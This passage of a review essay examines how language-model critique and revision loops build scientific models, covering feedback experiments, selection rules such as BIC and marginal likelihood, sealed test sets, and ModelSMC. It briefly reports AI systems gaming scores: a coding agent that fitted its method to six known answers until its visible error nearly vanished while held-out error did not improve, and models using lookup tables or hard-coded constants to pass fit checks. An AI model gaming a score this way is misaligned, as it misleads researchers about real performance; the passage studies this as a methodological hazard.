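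None of the three conditions omits feedback entirely. The closest comparison is FunSearch+, a rival method in the same paper that shows the language model a few earlier programs, ordered by score, without a critique. Its median was 254.58, about the same as ModelSMC's. The two methods also differ in other ways, including how they pick the earlier programs, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of critique. But it provides no evidence that a search without critique performs worse.

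The median run in each condition improved on the unextended neuron model, which scores roughly 260 for all ten recordings, by only a few points. A version of ModelSMC that keeps revising a single model, with written critiques throughout, improved more, reaching a median of 243.27 and also outperforming FunSearch+. Wahl and colleagues did not run that version without critiques, so its lead may come from the critiques or from the longer chain of revisions.

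### Good models sooner

The strongest result in favour of structured feedback concerns speed. *CellScientist* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than CriticAL, predicts how a drug changes the appearance of cells under a microscope. Its controlled experiment allows 768 versions of the predictor, and each revision changes one of five parts, such as how the predictor uses the drug's dose and structure.

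CellScientist reads several measures of the error and uses fixed rules to rank the parts that most need attention. It skips changes it has already tried, and a language model picks one of at most two that remain. The main control picks the part at random and then makes the same kind of change. Both start from the same predictor and fit the same number of candidates. The table gives CellScientist's average lead in the correlation between predicted and measured features, with 95% intervals across four test settings:

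| Candidates fitted, including the first | With Gemini 3 Pro | With Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.036 (0.028 to 0.045) | 0.036 (0.026 to 0.047) |
| 5 | 0.037 (0.029 to 0.045) | 0.034 (0.026 to 0.043) |
| 10 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.010) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.006) |

The early lead of 0.036 is large relative to the starting predictor's correlation, which was between 0.15 and 0.25, but it nearly disappears by ten candidates. It shrinks because random revisions usually reach the part that good routing revises at once. If one of the five parts matters most, two random revisions will include it about 36% of the time, and nine will include it 87% of the time. CellScientist did keep a lead of 0.018 at ten candidates over another control, which first drafts several different predictors and then improves the best one.

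The intervals suggest more certainty than the evidence supports, because the four settings come from only two data sets, each split in two ways. Within a single setting, the intervals over the five repeated runs include zero at three and five candidates. Results varied a great deal between runs with random routing but hardly at all with CellScientist, so part of CellScientist's benefit is reliability.

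In the second column, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny language model from 2024, did as well as Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the early lead must therefore come from the fixed rules, which the designers wrote, and the record of earlier attempts, rather than from the language model's judgement. In a separate test without that record, 98 of 180 proposals repeated an earlier one, compared with none of 170 with it.

Feedback helped here, which matters when a fit takes days. But the successful critique was a short list of rules of the form "if this measure is worse than that one, change this part", with a language model making the final choice.

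### Asking for a better answer

*Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges* (Ma and Ji, 2025) describes a classroom experiment published in *PNAS*. Thirty-three graduate students solved six prediction problems from Kaggle, a data science competition site, such as predicting outcomes for patients with cirrhosis. They could not write code and could instruct OpenAI's o1 or o3 only in plain language.

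About half of the students' conversations used self-refinement, in which the language model criticises and rewrites its own solution with no specific guidance. Of the four prompting strategies that Ma and Ji examined, only self-refinement was associated with significantly better results. Passing on error messages, naming software and naming statistical methods made no significant difference.

The students chose their own strategies, so those who asked for another improvement may also have been more ambitious or careful. Ma and Ji therefore ran a follow-up without students. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a solution to all six problems and then received the same message: "The performance is not good enough. Further improve your answer." The second solution beat the first in nearly 90% of cases and ranked an average of 11.5 percentile points higher against human competitors.

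Self-refinement improved on the first solution in nearly 90% of 18 cases, which is 16. A fresh second attempt at the same prompt would beat the first only half the time, and would win 16 or more of 18 about once in 1,500 experiments. The cases are not fully independent, since three language models share six problems, but luck is still an unlikely explanation, so I conclude that self-refinement made the solutions better.

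The average gain is less impressive after accounting for the budget. If a language model's attempts vary by about 20 percentile points, writing two independent solutions and submitting the better one would also gain about 11 points on average, provided there is a way to tell which is better, such as a validation set. Ma and Ji did not include this two-solution control.

The wording of the message matters more for this question. It was the same for every solution, good or bad, and contained no diagnosis. The first prompt had asked for code that solves the problem within an hour, not for the best possible accuracy. The second solution may be better only because the message asked for a better one. If so, a more demanding first prompt would produce an equally good solution.

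The message "not good enough" is a useful placebo for testing detailed critiques. If it improves most first drafts, a detailed critique has to improve them more before any of the gain can be attributed to its details. A detailed critique of some other model, with the names changed to fit, would be an even fairer placebo. If a reviser does equally well with the wrong critique, it is responding to the request to revise rather than to the critique's content.

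On six harder problems, such as detecting harmful patterns in the brain's electrical activity and predicting how RNA folds, o3 with self-refinement outperformed only about 20% of human competitors. This figure measures only the final result. There is no matching figure for o3 without self-refinement, so we can't tell whether refinement helped or by how much.

### Before the analysis or after it

Whether a critic helps can depend on where it is placed in the loop. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested this on 50 open-ended questions about gene activity in single cells. An agent, a language model that runs its own analyses, explored a data set and wrote an answer. GPT-4o then rated the answer from 1 to 5 by comparing its facts with those in a published paper. The task involves analysing data but not fitting a scientific model, so it applies to model revision only by analogy.

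| Average rating over three runs | No critic | Critic after the plan | Critic after the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

A critic that commented on the plan made both agents, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen, perform worse. It had no results at that stage and could only compare the plan with its own idea of a good one, much like a critic that receives a scientific model's code but no data. A critic that commented on the finished analysis helped GPT-OSS-120B considerably and may have slightly harmed Qwen.

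Panigrahi and colleagues add that the late critic mainly helped poor answers. Among answers that had scored 2 or less without a critic, the average score rose from 1.32 to 1.91 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 1.20 to 1.48 for Qwen, while Qwen's four best answers fell from 4.67 to 3.64. Some of this would happen without any critic, because if the agent just answered again, unlucky answers would tend to improve and lucky ones would tend to get worse. That could explain much of Qwen's pattern, but not why GPT-OSS-120B improved in all three groups of answers, including the best.

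Late critique also gave the agent time for more analysis. An agent told only to keep working might have improved the model as much, and that control is missing here too.

### What might reconcile the results

Feedback can help only if it contains something the language model doesn't already know. In the protein study, Opus knew from the start that the predictor needed more regularisation. After that, the report could help only by revealing finer faults, which are hard to detect from 96 measurements. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.10 for the first plate and 0.04 for all seven. Two predictors scored on the same proteins share much of this error, so the difference between them can be measured more precisely than either score. Still, a loop meant to find gains of 0.04 will often keep a useless edit or throw out a good one.

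By contrast, feedback helped a great deal in the repair test in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, where every program had a definite fault to report. Predictive checks nearly doubled the share of programs that revisers repaired.

Tasks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. The Kaggle solutions were quick first drafts that almost any review could improve, while the retuned rain scheme was much harder to beat. This can't be the whole explanation, because repeated feedback failed to find better protein predictors even though they existed. When Zeng and Luo later tried 120 configurations per assay on 672 random measurements, the one with the best cross-validated score beat the default by 0.072 on the test set.

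In the cloud study, results differed more between language models than between single attempts and four rounds of feedback. In *HEUREKABENCH*, the same kind of critic helped one agent but not the other. Some of these differences may come from the reviser, since language models vary widely in how well they carry out even exact instructions for a correction. A tiny language model was enough when the system relied almost entirely on rules, as in CellScientist.

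The budget may matter most, and a larger one can either reduce the benefit of critique or add to it. CellScientist's lead over random choice disappeared by the tenth candidate because its list of possible changes was short. For the rain equations, a language model could write any code, and twelve rounds gave it time to repair the many early schemes that did not work. Repetition therefore seems most useful where a first attempt often fails outright, and least useful where one piece of standard advice covers most of what is wrong.

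Whether the gain is worth having then depends on how much time and material each attempt takes. If fitting a candidate takes a second, a researcher can run a hundred independent attempts, and revision guided by critique has to produce a better model than the best of those. If each candidate needs a week on a supercomputer, or each round needs a new plate of proteins, reaching a good model at the third attempt instead of the tenth saves a lot of time or material, even if both searches would end with the same model.

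## Choosing among many revisions

A revision loop can produce hundreds of versions of a scientific model, some with sound changes and others with mechanisms based only on a critic's guess. A selection rule determines which versions the reviser builds on and which one the researcher receives. A bad suggestion survives selection when its version scores well by luck, when the score penalizes flexibility too little, or when there is no better version to choose.

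### The price of one more parameter

A loop that ranked versions by fit alone would keep nearly every added parameter. Kwon and colleagues rank DisCo's candidates by the BIC, which subtracts twice the log-likelihood from a penalty of ln n per parameter, where n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. With 100 observations, the penalty for one more parameter is about 4.6, so the parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 2.3, which means making the data more than ten times as probable. In general, it must make the data more than √n times as probable.

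A useless parameter passes this threshold by chance about 3% of the time. That risk is low for a single revision, but a loop that tries 20 unrelated useless terms has a 48% chance that at least one of them passes. The penalty per parameter stays at 4.6 points no matter how many terms the loop has tried.

BIC also counts only the parameters that the fitting software adjusts. If the reviser finds from the data that an exponent of 0.7 fits well and types 0.7 into the code, BIC adds no penalty for the exponent. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested 14 language models on 118 scientific problems and checked for tricks of this kind, such as lookup tables and large numbers of fitted constants. Up to 9% of the tasks failed the check, depending on the language model.

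### Parameters that no data can separate

Suppose an epidemic model has an infection rate β of 0.2 per day. A critic objects that β is too abstract, and the reviser replaces it with

β = c × p

where c is the number of contacts per day and p the chance of infection per contact. Ten contacts at 2% give 0.2, and so do four contacts at 5% or 20 contacts at 1%. All three predict the same case numbers on every day of the epidemic. The data can pin down the product but neither c nor p, so neither parameter is identifiable.

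The fitting software will print a value for each parameter even when the case counts don't determine it. That value comes from the prior or from where the search started, and a critic may then comment on it as though it were a finding. More case counts would not help, but a survey asking people how many others they meet would.

With 100 observations, the split makes BIC worse, because it adds a 4.6-point penalty without improving the fit. Often the redundancy is only approximate, as with the parameter pairs that DisCo's Cleaner looks for. BIC is less reliable in those cases, because its formula assumes that the data determine every parameter.

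### The best of 200 equal candidates

A DisCo run produces 200 candidates. Suppose they are all equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring candidate looks about 2.7 standard errors better than it is. If the standard error is 3 points, its score is about 8 points too good.

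In practice, the errors are not independent, because all candidates are evaluated on the same data. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls to about 0.9 standard errors, or 2.6 points, which can still be larger than the gain from a real improvement.

Selection can also discard good suggestions. If one candidate is truly better than the other 199 by one standard error, and the errors are independent, it ranks first only about 5% of the time.

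It does not help that the scores come from data kept out of the fit. Write each candidate's score as

score = true quality + error

The loop picks the candidate with the highest score, which favours candidates whose scores overstate their quality by chance. The winner's score is therefore too high on average. Scoring the same candidate on fresh data gives an estimate that is correct on average, because the error in the new score had no influence on the choice. This holds only if the fresh data never influenced the search, even through a critique, so the final test needs data that was not used for fitting, feedback or selection.

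In an extreme example from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent had to predict how well an AI model would do on 107 computer tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent developed its method with results from six AI models, and after each attempt it saw only the average prediction error on those six. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is too few to estimate the typical error, but nearly all of the apparent progress clearly came from fitting the method to six known answers, which the agent could do from the average error alone.

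A selection rule can also fail by ranking candidates on scores that are not comparable. Murphy found that a rival program, LLM-AutoSciLab, made very large errors when it had only ten observations. The program ranked some candidates by their fit to the training data and others by their score on validation data. The training scores favoured power laws in seven variables, which have almost as many constants as there were observations. Murphy changed the code to rank every candidate on the same validation data, and the error fell about ninefold.

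### Keeping a test set sealed

The usual remedy is to divide the data by purpose:

| Data | Used for | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Fitting and feedback | Critic and reviser, every round |
| Validation | Choosing one model after the search has ended | The selection program, once |
| Test | Scoring the chosen model | The researcher, once |

*Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (Suwandi, Yin and Murphy, 2026) follows this scheme. Its coding agents write kernels, which are functions that specify how similar a statistical model's outputs should be at two inputs. The agents never see the validation tasks. After the search, the software freezes all the kernels, picks one on 50 validation tasks and scores it on 60 test tasks from other families of problems. In six of seven searches by a group of three language models, the chosen kernel gave better predictions on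 the test tasks than the strongest standard kernel did.

A standard bound shows why freezing matters. If K frozen candidates get scores between 0 and 1 on n independent tasks, then with 95% probability every average lies within

√(ln(40K) / 2n)

of its true value. For 50 tasks, the margin is 0.25 with 12 candidates and 0.33 with 1,200, so a hundredfold increase in candidates widens it by only a third. But if the reviser sees the validation scores, K is no longer 12. It has to include every program the reviser might have written in response to any possible score, and the bound becomes useless.

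Choosing among revisions on validation data helps even without a strict guarantee. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) uses language models to rewrite logical problems so that a solver finishes sooner. For every search strategy, the version chosen on validation problems gave a larger overall speed-up on the test problems than the version that was fastest in training.

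A test set becomes less reliable with use. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) points out that a researcher who consults it repeatedly and changes the method in response has made it part of the search. Splitting the 27 dugongs into three separate sets would leave nine in each, too few for any of the three purposes. An honest researcher can either measure more dugongs or report that the winning score is too optimistic.

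### Letting the language model choose

Language models seem to be better at writing good equations than at recognising them. Huang and colleagues scored both the equations that each language model tried and the one it submitted. The weaker language models tried equations as good as those the leading ones tried, but submitted worse ones. When a language model produced several complete answers and chose one of them, it achieved only a small part of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought.

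A better fit is also a poor guide to scientific validity. Huang and colleagues took pairs of equations submitted for the same problem and compared their fit to held-out data with their validity, which they judged using a checklist from the literature. The better-fitting equation was the more valid one in 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, counting ties in validity as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a language model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

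Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, compared a language model's choice of equation with the choice by marginal likelihood. In each of 217 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 received 20 simulated observations and 12 candidate equations, which always included the true one.

| Problems | Claude Opus 5.5 picks the true equation | Marginal likelihood picks it |
|---|---|---|
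| Enzyme reactions | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Ecology and statistics | 18.5% | 63.0% |
| Forces and motion | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| Altered physical laws | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| All | 79.3% | 84.8% |

The overall lead of 12 runs combines large differences in both directions. One possible reason is that the marginal likelihood depends on the priors. Yuh and colleagues used the same general-purpose priors everywhere, and these may suit some laws better than others.

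### ModelSMC, step by step

ModelSMC, by Wahl and colleagues, does not try to find a single winner. It keeps a population of models and gives each one a weight. The method adapts sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that represent a probability distribution by a set of weighted samples. In ModelSMC, each sample is a program. For the neuron recordings, the population has 50 members and the search runs for 15 rounds:

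1. **Resampling.** The software draws 50 models from the current population, with chances proportional to their weights. A strong model may appear several times, and a weak one may disappear.
2. **Rewriting.** Each drawn model has an 80% chance of staying as it is. Otherwise, a language model rewrites it, with up to three of its ancestors and their critiques in the prompt. This produces about ten new models per round, or 150 per run.
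3. **Simulation.** The software draws parameter values from the prior and runs each new model with them, 5,000 times in all.
4. **Weighting.** A pretrained neural network uses these simulations to estimate how probable the real data are for given parameter values. Averaging over the parameter values gives the marginal likelihood, which sets the model's weight.
5. **Critique.** A language model reads the code and the score and writes the feedback for the next round.

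The averaging in the fourth step penalises needless flexibility. Suppose a reviser adds a term whose coefficient has a uniform prior from −50 to 50, and the data yield an estimate of this coefficient with a standard error of 1. The model without the term predicts an estimate near zero, while the model with the term spreads its probability over a range 100 units wide, so it gives any one value a density of about 0.01.

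| Estimate | Density without the term | Density with the term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 35 to 1 against the term |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.01 | 5 to 1 against |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.01 | 75 to 1 in favour |

An estimate of 2 would pass an ordinary significance test, but the marginal likelihood still favours the simpler model. With a prior ten times as wide, the densities in the third column are ten times smaller, and the term needs stronger evidence to be accepted. A correct term can therefore be rejected because its prior is too wide, which may have happened to the h-current in the neuron model.

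Splitting β into contacts and infection chance leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged if the priors for the two new parameters imply the same distribution for their product as the old prior for β. BIC, by contrast, penalizes the extra parameter.

### What the theorem assumes

Wahl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the weighted population approaches the true posterior over models as it grows without limit. That posterior combines each model's marginal likelihood with a prior, which here is how readily the language model would write that program without having seen the data. They state openly that the theorem describes an idealised version of ModelSMC:

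| Assumption | Practice |
|---|---|
| The language model can write every model that has some posterior probability | Nobody can verify this; if it fails, the population approaches the posterior over the models within reach |
| No weight can grow without limit | Hard to prove, though the estimated likelihoods are finite |
| New models are independent once their ancestors are drawn | Rewriting also depends on stored critiques and context |
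| The marginal likelihood is exact | A neural network estimates it from a few thousand simulations |

The weights also leave out a correction. The exact weight for a new model m would be

p(data | m) × p(m | earlier models) / q(m | earlier models, data, critiques)

where p in the fraction is the chance of writing m under the prior, and q is the actual chance, given the feedback. Suppose a critique makes the language model ten times as likely to add an M-current. Each resulting model should then get a tenth of the weight. Nobody can calculate q for a language model's feedback loop, so ModelSMC drops the fraction, and mechanisms that the critic likes end up with too much of the total weight.

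Wahl and colleagues also give two formulas for the weights. Their algorithm takes the geometric mean of the recordings' likelihoods, while an appendix describes a version that, at its default setting, multiplies them. Suppose one model leads another by 10 units of log-likelihood in total over ten recordings. The product makes its weight 22,000 times as large as the other's, and the geometric mean makes it only 2.7 times as large. Both formulas rank the models the same way, but only the product matches the posterior in the theorem.

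The method does work when conditions are close to ideal. In a test without a language model, Wahl and colleagues supplied 20 ready-made statistical models and generated data from one of them. The true model soon made up about 80% of the population. Its share could not have risen much further, because the software replaced a fifth of the population at random in each round.

### A missing hormone and a missing channel

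The kidney experiment starts from a published model of how the hormone aldosterone regulates potassium in the blood. Wahl and colleagues replaced the model's aldosterone feedback with a constant and used ModelSMC to try to recover the missing mechanism. The data were sparse, with potassium and aldosterone measured at five time points under each of four diets, or 40 values in total. In every run, the high-weight models used a narrow family of feedback mechanisms that closely resembled the original. The published mechanism may have been in the language model's training data, so the experiment is a better test of recovering a known mechanism than of discovering a new one.

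In the neuron experiment, the M-current on its own ranked first in nine of ten runs. Wahl and colleagues write at one point that M-current models have the lowest weights, which would make them the worst, but their ranking figure marks 1 as the best rank. "Lowest" probably refers to the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better.

Wahl and colleagues also ran a single chain to find out what the population contributes. The chain always revises the latest model, even if the last revision made it worse. Both methods produce about 150 new models. The table gives the median score of the best model over ten runs, with 90% intervals, and lower scores are better.

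| Task | Population | Single chain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic | −45,835 (−50,185 to −38,023) | −57,028 (−59,614 to −47,127) |
| Kidney | 42.85 (41.54 to 45.62) | 36.54 (34.95 to 38.31) |
| Neuron | 256.00 (255.05 to 260.50) | 243.27 (232.39 to 258.08) |

The single chain has the better median on all three tasks. The intervals overlap for the epidemic and neuron tasks but not for the kidney task. In a preprint from February 2026, which mostly used the smaller language model GPT-5-mini, the population did better on all three, so which method does better may depend on the language model or the settings.

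Depth may explain the chain's results, since the chain can make 150 revisions in a row, while no model in the population can go through more than 15. The chain also used more text per model, so the two methods did not have exactly the same budget. Still, these results provide no evidence that weighting and resampling lead to a better best model.

### What a population shows

The stronger argument for a population is that it can reveal a tie. Yuh and colleagues give the example of a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule that the enzyme works on (the substrate), or it may attach somewhere else on the enzyme. With S for the amount of substrate, and enough of the drug to double the relevant term, the reaction rates are:

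competing: 100 × S / (20 + S)

attaching elsewhere: 100 × S / (2 × (10 + S))

At S = 1, the rates are 4.8 and 4.5, too close to distinguish with a noisy measurement. At S = 100, they are 83 and 45. A loop that reports only the best-scoring model at low S would present one mechanism as the answer, perhaps only by chance. If the loop instead reports a population with both mechanisms at similar weights, readers can see that the question is open and which measurement would settle it. The program of Yuh and colleagues automates the choice of measurement by selecting the experiment predicted to give the most information about the equations and their parameters.

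The weights compare only the models in the population. Suppose three models have log marginal likelihoods of −100, −101 and −105. With equal priors, their probabilities are 73%, 27% and 0.5%. If somebody then proposes a fourth model that scores −90, the first model's probability drops from 73% to 0.005%. Nobody could have told from the earlier weights that all three models were poor. In one run by Yuh and colleagues, the true equation entered the population only after nine observations, and until then the program had divided all the probability among wrong equations.

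This limit affects the conclusions from the kidney and neuron experiments. Wahl and colleagues argue that the absence of competing high-weight mechanisms in the kidney model shows that the data rule out broad classes of hypotheses. It shows this only for hypotheses that the language model actually wrote down and the software tested. In the neuron experiment, they had a language model sort 1,445 of the generated models by the channels they contained:

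| Added channels | Share of models |
|---|---|
| M-current only | 75.0% |
| M-current and persistent sodium | 14.9% |
| M-current and h-current | 5.5% |
| M-current and A-type potassium | 2.4% |
| None | 0.7% |

Nearly 98% of the models contain an M-current, so the ranking gives some evidence about which channel works well alongside it, but little about whether another channel could replace it. The lack of alternatives may be due more to the critique of the starting model, which had recommended an M-current, than to the recordings.

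### How varied the proposals are

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested how far language models explore possible programs when no score determines which changes are kept. The programs were short instructions for an agent on a grid, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". A language model changed a program, then changed the result, and so on for 300 steps, with the software accepting every valid change. Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 such chains, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs.

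The study counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as left or right. In 300 steps, the language model produced a median of about ten skeletons per chain, and fewer than 20 in 87% of chains. Many of its chains ended up alternating between a few programs. A conventional method that replaces random parts of the program produced about 143 skeletons per chain, so the small programming language does not explain the language model's low variety.

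The wording of the request had a large and hard-to-predict effect on the number of skeletons produced. The language model produced an average of 1.7 skeletons per chain when asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when asked for "exploratory modifications". The number varied just as much between language models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225, although this comparison had only one chain for each combination of model and wording.

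These numbers do not apply directly to scientific models. The chains had no data, critiques or selection, any of which might lead a language model to produce new structures. The tests also did not include the strongest language models of late 2026. A critique could instead reduce variety by directing the language model towards one particular change.

If proposals repeat, the number of candidates overstates how much of the model space a loop has searched. Two hundred candidates that are near-copies of ten structures behave more like ten candidates. The bias from picking the best then falls from about 2.7 to 1.5 standard errors, but the true structure is also less likely to be among them. Agreement among the candidates is also weaker evidence, because 40 versions of one idea are not 40 independent results.

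Some loops try to keep their candidates from becoming too similar. DisCo evolves several groups of programs separately. Suwandi and colleagues run each new kernel on a fixed set of inputs and compare its output with that of earlier kernels, which shows when a new kernel repeats an old idea under a different name. They lower the score of a near-copy unless it predicts well. The same test would suit scientific models.
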